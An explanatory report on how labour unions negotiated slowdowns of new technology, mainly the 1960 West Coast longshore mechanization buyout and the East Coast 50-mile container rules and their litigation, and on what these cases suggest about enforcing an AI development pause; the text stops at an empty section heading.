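# Negotiated slowdowns of new technology by unions and what they imply for AI pauses

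## What union technology agreements and AI pauses are

Labour unions have several times persuaded employers to sign contracts that slowed the introduction of new technology. Shipping companies accepted terms on the container, newspaper publishers on computer typesetting, and Hollywood studios on generative AI. The companies wanted these technologies, but they negotiated limits with workers whose labour they still needed in the meantime. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for tools to control the speed of AI development. Could a contract like those the unions negotiated hold these companies to a pause?

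### How unions and employers bargain

A union is an organisation of workers that negotiates with an employer on their behalf. Most of its power comes from its ability to withdraw all the workers' labour at once, whereas one worker who objects to a machine can withdraw only their own by quitting. Successful negotiations end in a collective agreement, which is a contract between a union and one or more employers that sets terms of work for a fixed period, usually a few years. Competing employers sometimes negotiate a single contract together through an association, which is called multi-employer bargaining.

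Most of the cases come from the United States, where the National Labor Relations Act governs bargaining at private companies and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces it. The NLRB's *Collective bargaining rights* sets out the rules. An employer must bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment, which lawyers call mandatory subjects. If the talks reach an impasse, where neither side will move, the employer may impose terms it has already offered the union. Once the two sides sign a contract, neither may depart from it without the other's consent, except in extraordinary circumstances.

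Unions and employers often fight first about whether these duties cover a new machine. *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology* (Kresge, 2020), a survey of American contract clauses, found that some contracts let management choose the technology and give the union only a right to bargain over its impact. This narrower negotiation, over the consequences of a decision but not the decision itself, is called effects bargaining.

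A strike is a collective refusal to work, and a lockout is an employer's refusal to let workers in until they accept its terms. Both happen mainly between contracts. According to the NLRB, a side that wants to end or change an agreement must give notice and then keep to the old terms, with no strike or lockout, for 60 days or until the contract expires, whichever is later. Many agreements also ban strikes during their term, and an employer can dismiss workers who break the ban, with exceptions for protests against certain unfair practices, according to the NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike*.

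In return for promising not to strike, the union usually gets grievance arbitration, in which a neutral person decides whether the company has broken the agreement. A worker or the union first files a complaint, called a grievance, and union and company officials try to settle it. If they fail, it goes to the arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides. Three American building unions made this exchange with manufacturers of factory-built houses around 1970. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improving Productivity* (1971) records that their model agreements combined final and binding arbitration with a waiver of the right to strike for the contract's term.

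Union technology agreements have end dates. When a contract expires before the parties have agreed on the next one, almost all its terms stay in force while they bargain, but the arbitration clause and the no-strike promise lapse. A limit on a machine can therefore outlast the contract for a while, but there is no longer an arbitrator to enforce it, and the union is free to strike again. If the talks then reach an impasse, the employer may impose its last offer, which need not include the limit.

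### Four forms of negotiated slowdown

In a negotiated slowdown, an employer bargaining with a union agrees to delay, limit or put conditions on a technology. These slowdowns take four forms.

- Delay: the employer may bring in the technology, but later. The hotel workers' union UNITE HERE won 165 days' notice of new technology at Marriott, in Kresge's account.
- Permission with conditions: the employer may use the machine if it meets certain terms. Some contracts fix a minimum number of workers to operate a piece of equipment, and others allow new technology only for work that overloads the existing staff.
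- Buyout: workers drop their resistance in return for money or job guarantees. In 1960 employers on the West Coast docks promised $27.5 million for retirement and wage protection, and the longshore union accepted labour-saving devices.
- Outright ban: the employer agrees not to use the technology at all. The Teamsters' 2018 contract with the delivery company UPS forbids lie detector tests as a condition of employment.

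These categories overlap. Notice is the mildest form of delay, since a hotel chain that plans its purchases a year ahead loses little by announcing them 165 days before installation, while the union gains time to bargain over the effects. A trial period can be much stronger. Kresge describes contracts under which the company tries the technology, a study measures its effects on the work, and the final decision depends on the result, so a delay may become a ban.

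Bans tend to turn into buyouts. American butchers' unions used to write into their contracts a list of the cuts of meat that a supermarket could bring in from outside, which kept the remaining cutting in the store. The union could then sell additions to the list. In the Philadelphia area in 1971, it let the chains bring in ground meat and some boneless cuts. In the same settlement, skilled meatcutters got $30 more a week that year, a further $25 the next, and a guarantee that no member would lose a job to the changes. The negotiators could not tell the Bureau of Labor Statistics how much of the raise was payment for allowing in the additional meat.

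A union's refusal to work with a technology differs from a contract that bans it. In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians forbade its members to make records, without the agreement of any record company. The stoppage put pressure on the companies, and in 1943 and 1944 they agreed to a buyout. They promised royalties on record sales to a union fund that paid for free concerts, and the musicians resumed recording.

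Kresge's oldest examples date from the 1940s, and some of the early clauses let a union block a technology altogether. Such clauses were more common in the mid-twentieth century than they are now. Recent contracts tend to provide for notice, consultation and conditions on use.

### Machine-breaking, regulation and pledges

Workers have also stopped machines without negotiating. The Luddites, English textile workers of the 1810s, smashed them. Machine-breaking doesn't need the employer's consent, so it leaves the employer with no obligation afterward. A negotiated slowdown is an agreement that binds the employer, who normally signs it in exchange for something.

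Regulation also doesn't require consent, but the state enforces it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable systems. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the company contested the order but complied, and had restored access by July 1 after training a filter against the safeguard bypass that had worried the government. A company under an export-control order has much less room to hold out for better terms than a union would have in that position.

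Legislation and union contracts also differ in reach. The Teamsters have tried both. *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025) reports that the union and its allies twice got a bill through California's legislature to ban self-driving trucks with no human driver aboard, but the governor vetoed it both times. The ban would have covered every trucking company in the state, including those whose drivers aren't unionized. A contract doesn't need a governor's approval, but it covers only the parties who sign it. Nearly 90% of American workers have no union representation, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026), so even a very good clause leaves most workplaces untouched.

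A pledge is a promise a company makes on its own. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive said the company had put off the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the work of making a model's behaviour match human intentions). StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage, in which he calls the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well have been a real sacrifice, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral. They differ from a collective agreement because no other party would have had the right to take Anthropic to arbitration if it had changed its mind in the second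 week.

### What an AI pause would stop

An AI pause is a deliberate, temporary halt or slowing of the development of more capable AI models. Some people in the debate prefer a narrower definition that excludes slowing. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down in the same essay. Under the definition used here, Anthropic's six-week delay was a small pause by one company.

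Development is the training of a model, and deployment is its release or its use in a workplace. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 stopped deployment. Customers lost access to finished models, but the order did not restrict the training of new ones. Anthropic's delay in November held up the development of a new model and did not affect the models customers were already using.

Proposals for a larger-scale pause mostly work by limiting computing power. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that states prohibit any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. To keep this limit effective, states would also monitor AI chips, track the production of new ones, and restrict research that would let developers get the same capabilities below the threshold. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes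 three activities an authority might need to restrict: training, post-training (further training that refines a model after the main run) and inference (running the model).

Training and post-training are development. Inference is mostly deployment, but it is also part of development when an AI company runs its own models to do AI research, because the company is using the technology in its workplace to build the next version. Barnett and colleagues include uncontrolled automated research among the reasons for restricting inference. An ordinary union clause about the use of AI at work would therefore affect AI development if signed at an AI developer, but not if signed at a hotel.

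Everywhere else, union technology agreements are nearly all about deployment. *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025) reviewed over 500 contracts and collected provisions from more than 175 of them. The provisions cover how employers introduce and use technologies and who oversees that use. Members' reports fit this pattern. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Equitable Growth, 2026) reports that, of 1,634 American union members surveyed in early 2025, about 38% said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance, most often a duty to notify workers. More than 40% were unsure what their contract contained, so the 38% figure probably reflects members' knowledge as much as the contracts themselves.

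A few clauses come closer to covering how technology is developed. Kresge found agreements that give a joint union-management committee a role in engineering decisions and product design. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* reports that journalists' and screenwriters' unions have won terms such as advance notice when a company wants to license their work for training AI models. Neither kind of clause gives unions anything close to a right to stop a training run.

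Union technology agreements differ from AI pauses mainly in whom they constrain. Hotel workers can delay a machine because it has to be installed where they work, but they have no power over the factory that makes it, which can keep selling to other hotels. An AI pause is a demand on the companies that develop the technology. The workers there are the engineers and researchers who build the models, and their reasons to object are very different from those of a docker whose job is about to disappear.

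Partial coverage is also worth less in an AI pause than in a union agreement. A limit on deployment that covers half an industry still protects the workers in that half, but a pause that covers half the developers might protect nobody if the main fear is the most capable model anyone trains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up. Acting late is also a bigger problem for a pause, because an employer can remove a machine after installing it, but a rule about training has no effect on a dangerous model that already exists. *The Closing Window* argues that never training such models is far easier than containing them afterwards. Limits on deployment could still slow development indirectly by reducing what customers pay for AI, but the union contracts were not written for that purpose.

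### Four questions for every case

A union can win concessions in exchange for its agreement only if its members can halt work the employer needs, so each case begins with the workers who could have shut down the pier, the press or the film set by staying away. For AI, the group that would have to stop work may be large and scattered. In Anthropic's view, a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions.

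Employers accepted slower automation in exchange for labour peace, looser work rules, or permission to automate later, and the unions got money or security. It is less clear what an AI developer would accept in exchange for a pause. The only condition a developer has named is restraint by its rivals. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or stop if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

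Union members in a hotel can check compliance with a technology agreement themselves, because they see a new machine arrive and can file a grievance that afternoon. Compliance with an AI pause would be harder to check. Training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", as Anthropic puts it, and a developer that secretly broke the pause could take the lead. The company adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Unions and employers have long dealt with the last of these through arbitration clauses, which name the adjudicator.

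An employer's replacement capacity is its ability to keep producing without the workers who object. Under American law, a company may not dismiss workers for striking over pay or conditions, but the NLRB notes that it can replace them under certain circumstances. The replacement may be another worker, a manager or the disputed machine itself. At an AI developer, replacement by machine is already well advanced. Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the lines of code it merges into production to Claude, and writing code is a large part of the work a striking engineer would withhold.

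## Consent sold for guarantees: the West Coast docks from 1960

Dockers on the American West Coast agreed to a buyout on October 18, 1960. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), let employers bring in labour-saving machinery and change the way its members worked in exchange for $29 million. The employers promised $27.5 million of this that October, and the other $1.5 million came from an interim contract in 1959. They bargained through the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), which represented all the large shipping and cargo-handling companies on the coast and most of the small ones.

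### The rules the union gave up

The dockers had built up working rules since the 1930s, some in their contracts and others that they simply imposed on the job. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) contains the new terms, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) describes the practices they replaced.

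- Sling loads: cranes lifted cargo in slings, and the old rule capped many loads at 2,100 pounds. Employers could now order any safe weight wherever the cargo or the method had changed. The cap survived for loads that dockers built by hand in the old way.
- Multiple handling: cargo that arrived on a pallet had to go down on the dock and onto another pallet before it could go aboard. Employers could now move it straight from truck to ship.
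- Gang sizes: each hatch had eight men in the hold, and four of them rested while the other four worked. The minimum fell to four, plus two for unloading by hand or four for loading by hand.

A company that introduced a new method had to discuss the size of the crew with the union, but if they disagreed, it could use its own number while the dispute went through the grievance procedure. The dockers had to keep working in the meantime unless they had a genuine health or safety objection, and the union promised not to use such objections as "a gimmick". Disputes that the two sides couldn't settle went to a neutral Coast Arbitrator. Sam Kagel held that post from 1948 to 2003, according to his *Interview with Sam Kagel* (2005).

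The union kept one general limit, a ban on "speed up", which the two sides defined as an onerous workload on an individual worker. They expressly excluded extra output that came from machinery or from dropping the old rules, so a docker could not use the ban to object to a new method that replaced him.

### The price

The employers paid $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years from January 1961. Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979) puts longshore labour costs on the coast at $98 million in 1960, so the fund added about 5%. *One Union's plan for automation* (1964), in The Western Canadian Lumber Worker, summarised for other unionists a joint brochure in which the union and employers explained how the money was divided. The union called $3 million a year the men's "share of the machine", and this went mainly on retirement and death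 benefits. The other $2 million a year, or $11 million in all, bought the working rules, which the union regarded as its members' property, and was held in reserve for a wage guarantee.

Before anyone could draw on the guarantee, the two sides tried to shrink the workforce without dismissals. They promised that no fully registered docker would lose his job to the machines. They had stopped registering new men in 1958, and they expected deaths and normal retirements to remove about 4% of the workforce each year. At that rate, about a fifth of the men would have left by the time the agreement expired in July 1966.

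The guarantee was 35 hours' wages a week at the basic rate, or $111.65 by July 1963. It applied when new machines or methods cut a port's average below 140 hours per docker over four weeks, but not when a recession did. The employers' liability was capped at $5 million a year. If that proved too little, all the guarantees and benefits would shrink in proportion, so the dockers carried the risk that machines would displace more men than expected.

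The employers could also pay less if the union broke its side of the bargain. Whenever the union or a local branch defied an arbitrator's ruling or stopped work in violation of the agreement, the PMA could withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund, about one day's share of the annual payment, and never had to make up the difference. The two sides negotiated the amount for each stoppage, and the Coast Arbitrator set it if they couldn't agree.

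The penalty was modest. Spread across 10,000 registered men, it came to less than $1.40 each per day, or about half an hour's pay in 1960. A docker who stopped work was already losing his wages. But a stoppage in Seattle also took money from a fund that paid for retirements in San Francisco, which gave dockers at other ports a reason to object. The employers could also collect the penalty without suing anyone.

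### What one docker gained

A fully registered man who turned 62 in the summer of 1963 after 25 years on the docks could retire at once on $220 a month for three years. The total, $7,920, equaled about 71 weeks of the guaranteed wage. At 65 he would move to the ordinary industry pension, then $115 a month, and could also claim Social Security.

A worker who preferred to keep working until 65 received the same $7,920 as a lump sum. The benefit made early retirement affordable but didn't reward it, since a worker who stayed also earned three more years of wages. If work became very scarce, the union and the PMA could force workers to retire at 62 on $320 a month each, or $11,520 over the three years.

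A 40-year-old gained much less cash. He had protection against layoffs and a wage guarantee, but he didn't need the guarantee because trade boomed in the early 1960s, partly due to the Vietnam War. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, an account on a San Francisco history website, reports that $13 million was left in the fund in 1966. That is more than the $11 million reserved for the guarantee, so the guarantee had probably paid out little or nothing. The union voted to share the surplus among the full-time dockers, who got $1,200 each. In return for this money and the guarantee, the younger docker had given up the right to rest for half of his shift.

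### Why Bridges sold, and who paid for it

The ILWU, led by its president Harry Bridges, chose to sell its consent rather than defend the rules and fight each machine as it arrived. Keesling traces that decision to 1957, after the union had studied where the shipping industry was heading. Dock labour was expensive, and trucks and railways were already taking cargo that used to travel along the coast by ship. The union's leaders thought new methods were inevitable and feared that the government would impose a worse settlement if they held out.

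Bridges had also tried for years to form a common front with the dockers' union on the East Coast. His talks with its president failed just before the 1959 negotiations. According to Keesling, Bridges then returned to the West Coast and took up the new approach. An agreement covering both coasts would have made it much harder for shippers to send cargo around a strike. Without one, the ILWU could close only its own ports, and shippers could still use other routes.

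Since the early 1950s, the employers had been offering a guaranteed wage in exchange for the freedom to use machinery as they chose. The deal suited the union's workforce because the average docker was well over 45, and a large share of the members stood to gain from retirement money within a few years. Bridges was not hostile to the machines themselves. In his introduction to the joint brochure, he wrote that "they lighten labor" and that unions must use them to shorten hours.

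The bargain was good for the men who made it. West Coast dockers fell into three groups. "A" men were fully registered, belonged to the union and had first call on jobs. "B" men were partially registered and took the work that was left. Casual workers worked only on the busiest days. The fund covered only men who already had full registration in 1960. Men who gained full registration later had no claim on the money for the working rules because, in the words of the joint explanation, they "were not party to the bargain".

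"B" men and casuals received none of the money, and their lost work helped to keep the "A" men secure. The union and the PMA agreed that when machines reduced the work available, they would cut the share that went to anyone other than regular dockers. This protected the "A" men's hours without costing the fund anything. Casuals who found no work had not been laid off, because they had never had permanent jobs.

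FoundSF's *B Men and Automation* argues that even among the union's members, only the older men who qualified for the retirement bonus gained. That is fair about the cash, at least before the 1966 payout, but it undervalues the promise of no layoffs. An "A" man of 40 had a job guarantee in an industry that was about to need far fewer people.

### The guarantee lapses as containers arrive

The two sides renewed the agreement in July 1966 for five years. The employers' annual payment rose to $6.9 million and the retirement benefit to $13,000. To encourage prompt retirement, the negotiators agreed that a docker who stayed on after qualifying for the full benefit would lose $83.33 of it for each extra month, up to a total of $3,000. But the renewal dropped the wage guarantee, and, in Keesling's words, "no one was guaranteed a job". Delegates from the ports recommended the contract by only 52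 votes to 30.

This was bad timing, because productivity rose most sharply in the late 1960s, when containers spread, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977). The guarantee had looked unnecessary because trade was booming and most cargo still moved piece by piece. The Oakland Museum of California's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* puts the labour needed for a ship at 11,088 hours before containers and about 850 after. Much of the remaining work was packing and unpacking containers, which could move to inland warehouses where employers used other workers, many of them Teamsters.

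In July 1971 about 15,000 dockers began the first coastwide strike in 23 years. They wanted a full week's work or pay, the end of the mechanization fund, and control of container packing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975* records 134 days of closed ports, in two stretches. Between them, President Nixon obtained an 80-day injunction under the Taft-Hartley Act, which lets a court suspend a strike that threatens national health or safety. Before the dockers returned to work in February 1972, Congress passed a bill to force the dispute into arbitration, but Nixon signed it only after the strike ended.

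The settlement revived the guarantee in a new form. "A" men got 36 hours' pay a week, and "B" men, who had not been covered before, got 18. The settlement again capped the employers' liability, at $5.2 million a year. Employers were to raise part of the money through a tax of $1 a ton on containers that non-members packed or unpacked near the ports, but a federal judge ruled the tax illegal in May. The government's Pay Board, which was then trying to curb inflation, had already cut the first-year raise from 72 cents an hour to 42.

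The 1971-72 strike won back a guarantee that the union had given away in 1966, and the next contract, in 1973, added a promise that only normal attrition would reduce the registered workforce unless both sides agreed otherwise. That record is somewhat better than Richard Boyden suggests in FoundSF's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed*, which argues that the union lost the job-security demands that mattered and that the wage increase was a sop. The employers, who by 1973 were paying $6 million a year into the guarantee plan, also strengthened their own protection. They could withhold $115,385 a week, a full week's contribution, if the dockers broke the contract.

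### From cash to the jobs that remained

The 2002 dispute was over information technology. The employers wanted scanners, cameras and satellite positioning to do the work that clerks did with clipboards. They locked the dockers out for ten days, until President George W. Bush obtained the first Taft-Hartley injunction in 30 years. Labor Notes' *Longshore Union Calls It a Win* reported that the technology would eliminate 400 to 600 clerks' jobs, but that the clerks who held them would have work on the docks until they retired. Pensions rose by almost 60%.

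The union also won the work that the new systems created. The two sides' *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document* (2002) gave dockers the job of operating all machinery "now or hereafter used in moving cargo", with some exceptions for existing arrangements. This is a work-preservation rule, which reserves a kind of work, or whatever replaces it, for the workers who have traditionally done it. The ILWU was still giving its consent in return for benefits, but future jobs now made up more of what it received.

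By 2008 the machines no longer needed drivers, and negotiators had toured automated terminals in Europe, Australia and Virginia. In section 1.72 of their agreement, they accepted that robotics "will replace a certain number of equipment operators". In return, ILWU members got the work of maintaining and repairing the new equipment, except at certain listed terminals. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Summary Letter* (2019) quotes the arbitrator John Kagel calling this a "quid pro quo" and a huge gain for the union in 2010. Two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach then automated. Kagel later refused the union's request for more workers on the robotic cranes at one of them.

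The Pacific Maritime Association wrote that letter to defeat a Los Angeles union branch's appeal against a permit for a third automated terminal, at Pier 400. It argued that the union had already accepted automation in bargaining and had never challenged the employers' right to it in arbitration. The employers had an interest in saying this, but the contract supports them. Section 15 forbids the union to interfere with labour-saving devices, in terms close to those of 1960. The branch went to the harbour authorities because its contract gave it no way to stop the project.

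The 2014 contract kept the right to automate and ran until 2022 after an extension. ILWU members ratified the next contract in August 2023, and it expires on July 1, 2028.

### Did the buyout slow the machines?

The 1960 agreement didn't require employers to wait until a set date before introducing machines, or limit how many they could install. Its negotiators hoped that productivity would rise no faster than men left the industry, but they didn't require it. Under its terms, employers paid to have obstacles to new technology removed. The employers did well out of it. Keesling estimates that by 1977 they had saved about $4.1 billion compared with what labour would have cost at 1960 productivity, though that figure includes the effect of containers, which other ports were also adopting.

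Lincoln Fairley, the ILWU's research director from 1946 to 1967, took part in the negotiations and later wrote a history of them. In a passage quoted by Air Freight News, he concluded in 1979 that dockers had accepted the machines partly because they seemed inevitable and partly because they made the work easier. He thought the setback to the men was temporary and came mostly from developments nobody had foreseen. Boyden and *B Men and Automation* argue that the union got too little in return for its consent, and for too few of its people. Fairley was defending a plan he had helped to make, but he and the critics agree that the machines came in and disagree only about whether the terms were fair.

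The case that the dockers slowed new technology rests mostly on the years before they sold their consent. Employers had asked for a free hand since the early 1950s and didn't get it until 1960. The interim contract of 1959 admitted new machines but barred cuts in gang sizes for up to a year while talks continued. After 1960, the union could still dispute how many people a machine needed. A trade journal quoted by the Pacific Maritime Association reported that, until the two sides reformed local arbitration in 2015, this uncertainty had led some terminal operators to hold back from investing hundreds of millions of dollars in automation.

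The second reading explains why the employers paid at all, since the dockers could otherwise have caused delays. The first describes what happened once the employers had paid, and it fits the agreement itself better. A buyout can work for people who mainly object to losing their living to a machine, because money or another job can meet that objection. It would work badly for AI researchers who want a pause because they think the technology is dangerous, since they would have to give up the pause to get the money.

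## Rules that reserve work for union members: the East Coast docks

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, faced the same machines as the West Coast union. The West Coast dockers gave up their working rules in exchange for money in 1960. The ILA took money too, but from the late 1960s it also tried to keep the work for its members through a work-preservation rule. The West Coast dockers did not win a rule of this kind until 2002.

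The work at issue was packing containers (called "stuffing") and unpacking them ("stripping"). On the East Coast too, this work was moving inland to other workers.

### A royalty and a guaranteed income

New York's employers, bargaining together as the New York Shipping Association, signed their first container clause in 1959, two years after the first oceangoing container ship appeared in the port. The clause, which the Supreme Court quoted in a 1980 ruling, let employers use any type of container "without restriction or stripping by the union". In return, they paid a royalty on containers that non-ILA workers packed or unpacked away from the pier.

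A container royalty is a fee that shipping lines pay per container. The 1959 royalty exempted containers packed by ILA members, which gave the lines a reason to let dockers do the packing, but the lines sent more and more containers inland. Under the version in force in 1974, a line paid once for each container, at the first port in the continental United States where ILA members handled it. There were two royalties by then, and the dockers could spend one of them only on fringe benefits. The current contract has several more, two of which help to pay for the dockers' health plan.

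Containers carried only 3% of New York's general cargo in 1966. The next year the ILA demanded that its members pack and unpack every container that crossed the piers. A 57-day strike followed in 1968, and the settlement included a fund for fringe benefits and a guaranteed annual income, according to the appeals court opinion in *New York Shipping Association Inc v. Federal Maritime Commission* (OpenJurist). A guaranteed annual income pays a docker for a set amount of work each year, and the fund makes up the difference when the port has less work than that.

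New York's employers paid into the fund in proportion to the hours of dock labour they used, which favoured container companies. A company that switched to containers needed far fewer hours, so its payments fell even as the switch left more men dependent on the guarantee. Companies that still handled loose cargo would have to cover more of the bill. The employers quarrelled for years over how to divide the cost, and the dispute went to the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean shipping, and then to the courts.

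The royalty gave dockers a share of the savings, and the guarantee supported those who had lost hours. Neither payment limited the number of containers, so a shipping line that paid both could mechanize as fast as it liked.

### The 50-mile rule

The 1968 strike also produced the Rules on Containers, which the two sides adopted in 1969 as a compromise on the union's demand to handle every container. They tightened the rules several times. By 1974, ILA members had to pack or unpack a container at the pier if the work would otherwise be done within 50 miles of the port by anyone other than the cargo owner's own employees. The distance came from New York, where the phrase "50 miles from Columbus Circle" had been used to settle some early grievances.

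Four businesses show how the rule worked in New York:

- A manufacturer in Newark could fill a container with its own goods, using its own staff, and send it straight to the ship.
- A freight consolidator in Newark, which combines small shipments from several customers, had to deliver the goods loose to the pier for dockers to pack.
- A consolidator in Chicago could pack as it pleased, because it was outside the 50 miles.
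- An importer could have a container unpacked at a public warehouse in Newark, but only if the goods were staying there for at least 30 days.

About 80% of containers crossed the piers intact under these rules, and dockers packed or unpacked the other 20%. Sometimes someone else would do the same work again a few miles away.

The consolidators and truckers had no contract with the ILA, so the union applied the rule to them through the shipping lines, which owned or leased the containers. The lines promised not to supply containers to consolidators within the 50-mile zone. A line owed the container royalty fund $1,000 for each container handled in violation of the rule. If it had not paid within 30 days of losing its last appeal, dockers could stop handling its containers altogether.

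Two consolidators in the New York area, Dolphin and San Juan, used non-union labour to pack containers for shipment to Puerto Rico. The shipping lines that had supplied the containers incurred about $47,000 in fines and then refused to supply any more. The lines said they had dealt with Dolphin only because its paperwork gave Massachusetts as the containers' origin. San Juan had apparently listed Chicago.

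The negotiators had expected this kind of evasion. If a company moved just outside the 50 miles to escape the rule, the union and the employers could agree to treat its new site as if it were inside. If a container's paperwork didn't clearly show whether the rule applied, dockers got the work.

### Preserving work and taking it

Consolidators and truckers complained to the NLRB. Federal labour law forbids a union and an employer to agree that the employer will stop doing business with another company, and it forbids a union to pressure one company into dropping another. The Rules looked like a plain breach because they had led the lines to cut off Dolphin.

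But the courts had already narrowed these prohibitions. They allowed a union to bargain over how an employer treated its own workers, even if other companies lost business as a result. They objected only when the union's real target was somewhere else, which lawyers call a secondary aim. In its 1980 ruling the Supreme Court set out two conditions for a lawful work-preservation agreement:

- The agreement must aim to preserve work that the union's members have traditionally done.
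- The employer who signs it must have the power to assign that work. If it has no such power, the union is probably trying to influence whoever does.

Carpenters had met both conditions in 1967, when the Court upheld a contract that let them refuse to handle prefabricated doors. A machine could finish a door in eight minutes, while a carpenter on site took more than an hour. But fitting doors was the carpenters' traditional work, and their employer chose which doors to buy. Pipefitters failed the second condition ten years later. They had refused to install climate-control units that came with factory-fitted pipes, but the general contractor had specified the units, so the pipefitters' own employer had no control over the choice.

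The dockers' case depended on how to describe their work. The NLRB described it as packing and unpacking containers away from the pier. Dockers had never done that, so the NLRB concluded that the ILA was trying to take other people's jobs. In 1980 the Supreme Court rejected this description by five votes to four. Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out that the NLRB's description would stop dockers from ever claiming a part in packing containers, because the container had moved the work to places where they had never worked. The carpenters would have lost on the same reasoning, since they had never finished doors in a factory. Marshall told the NLRB to start from what dockers did before the container and ask how closely the work in the Rules was related to it.

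Chief Justice Warren Burger argued in dissent that a container functions as part of the ship at sea and as part of a truck on the road. He concluded that dockers could claim the work of handling containers on the pier, but not of handling their contents once the containers had left it. This was a strong objection, because truckers' and consolidators' employees had been loading and unloading vehicles before containers existed. The majority answered that the legal test is what a union is trying to protect, and that a new machine can threaten two groups of workers at once.

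The Court sent the case back without approving the Rules. In 1983 the NLRB upheld them in general, but made an exception for two groups that had handled cargo near the ports before containers were introduced: truckers who stopped nearby to rearrange their loads, and warehouses that stored goods for reasons unrelated to shipping. Containers could now go straight to either group, so dockers no longer needed to handle the cargo at the pier. The NLRB reasoned that a union could not preserve work that technology had eliminated.

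The labor board lost again, by six votes to three, in the Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. International Longshoremen's Assn., AFL-CIO, et al* (1985). Justice William Brennan wrote that unions negotiate such agreements because work is being eliminated. Harm to outsiders, "no matter how severe", did not make an agreement unlawful unless the union also had a secondary aim.

The Supreme Court used the idea of taking other people's work to mean that a union seeks new tasks or a monopoly when its members' own jobs are not under threat. Brennan's example was a 1945 case in which New York electricians and their employers agreed to boycott electrical equipment from outside the city. The boycott benefited workers at local equipment factories, who had different employers, but did not protect the electricians' own work.

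The Rules survived because containers threatened dockers' jobs and the shipping lines controlled the containers. It also helped that the ILA had claimed only local work. Marshall had warned in 1980 that following containers far inland would require "a wholly different analysis". The ILA's purpose mattered as much as the wording of the Rules. In one of the cases, the NLRB found that the union had unlawfully used the Rules to try to organize two non-union companies away from the piers.

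### Lawful in labour law, unlawful in shipping law

Shipping lines must publish their prices and conditions in documents called tariffs. The lines had to include the Rules in their tariffs because the Rules determined which customers could use a container and how. Congress had removed the Federal Maritime Commission's authority over dock labour agreements but not over tariffs, so the businesses that had lost under labour law could also complain to the Commission. In 1981 the Commission opened a case that named more than 140 shipping lines.

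The laws that the Federal Maritime Commission enforces protect the shipping lines' customers, especially small ones. A large manufacturer could fill a container at its own plant, but a small exporter with only a few crates needed a consolidator, and the Rules denied it that service within 50 miles of the port. The Commission's *26th Annual Report for Fiscal Year 1987* (1987) records its decision of August 3, 1987, that the Rules were unreasonable and unjustly discriminatory. The Commission ordered the lines to stop publishing and enforcing them.

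A judge within the Commission had earlier upheld the Rules after weighing the benefit to dockers against the harm to other businesses, and had found no evidence of a measurable financial loss. The commissioners refused to make that comparison, calling it "an illogical and intellectually untenable exercise", according to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (1988). In their view, a shipping line could not escape its duties to its customers by signing a contract with a union. They considered the dockers' interests only when choosing the remedy, and gave the two sides 90 days to find another way to accommodate those interests.

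The ILA and the shipping lines appealed together, arguing that the Commission had undermined a right the Supreme Court had just confirmed. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *New York Shipping Ass'n, Inc. v. Federal Maritime Com'n* (1988), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1989. The appeals judges reasoned that labour law lets a union ask for a work-preservation rule but never obliges an employer to grant one, so the Commission had taken away nothing that labour law guaranteed. The logic is sound, but it left the dockers with a right to bargain for something that no shipping line could lawfully give them.

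The Rules survived under labour law but not under shipping law because the two legal tests differed. The Supreme Court considered the union's purpose and treated the effect on outsiders as irrelevant, whereas the Commission considered how the lines treated their customers, whatever the union's purpose. The Rules had also survived an antitrust challenge in 1970, when another appeals court held that the exemption for labour agreements covered them.

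This litigation limited steady enforcement of the Rules to at most about six years out of 20. The Justice Department noted that the ILA and the lines could not enforce them consistently until 1983, because the NLRB had obtained injunctions while its cases were pending. The Supreme Court closed the last appeal in 1989.

The *Master Contract*, the current agreement between the ILA and the employers' association, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), still includes the Rules as an appendix and provides that they "shall remain in effect". A few pages later, however, it discusses "any chance of reacquiring the work of stuffing and stripping containers", which the Rules once reserved for dockers. The two sides agree that winning this work back would require workers on locally competitive pay "without any restrictive rules".

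A narrower version of the idea has more effect in the current contract. If technology allows a terminal operator to move dock work elsewhere, the operator must move it to a site in the port area and have ILA members do it. This rule covers only the employers' own operations, so it doesn't limit whom their customers may use to pack containers.

### The 2024 strike and the contract to 2030

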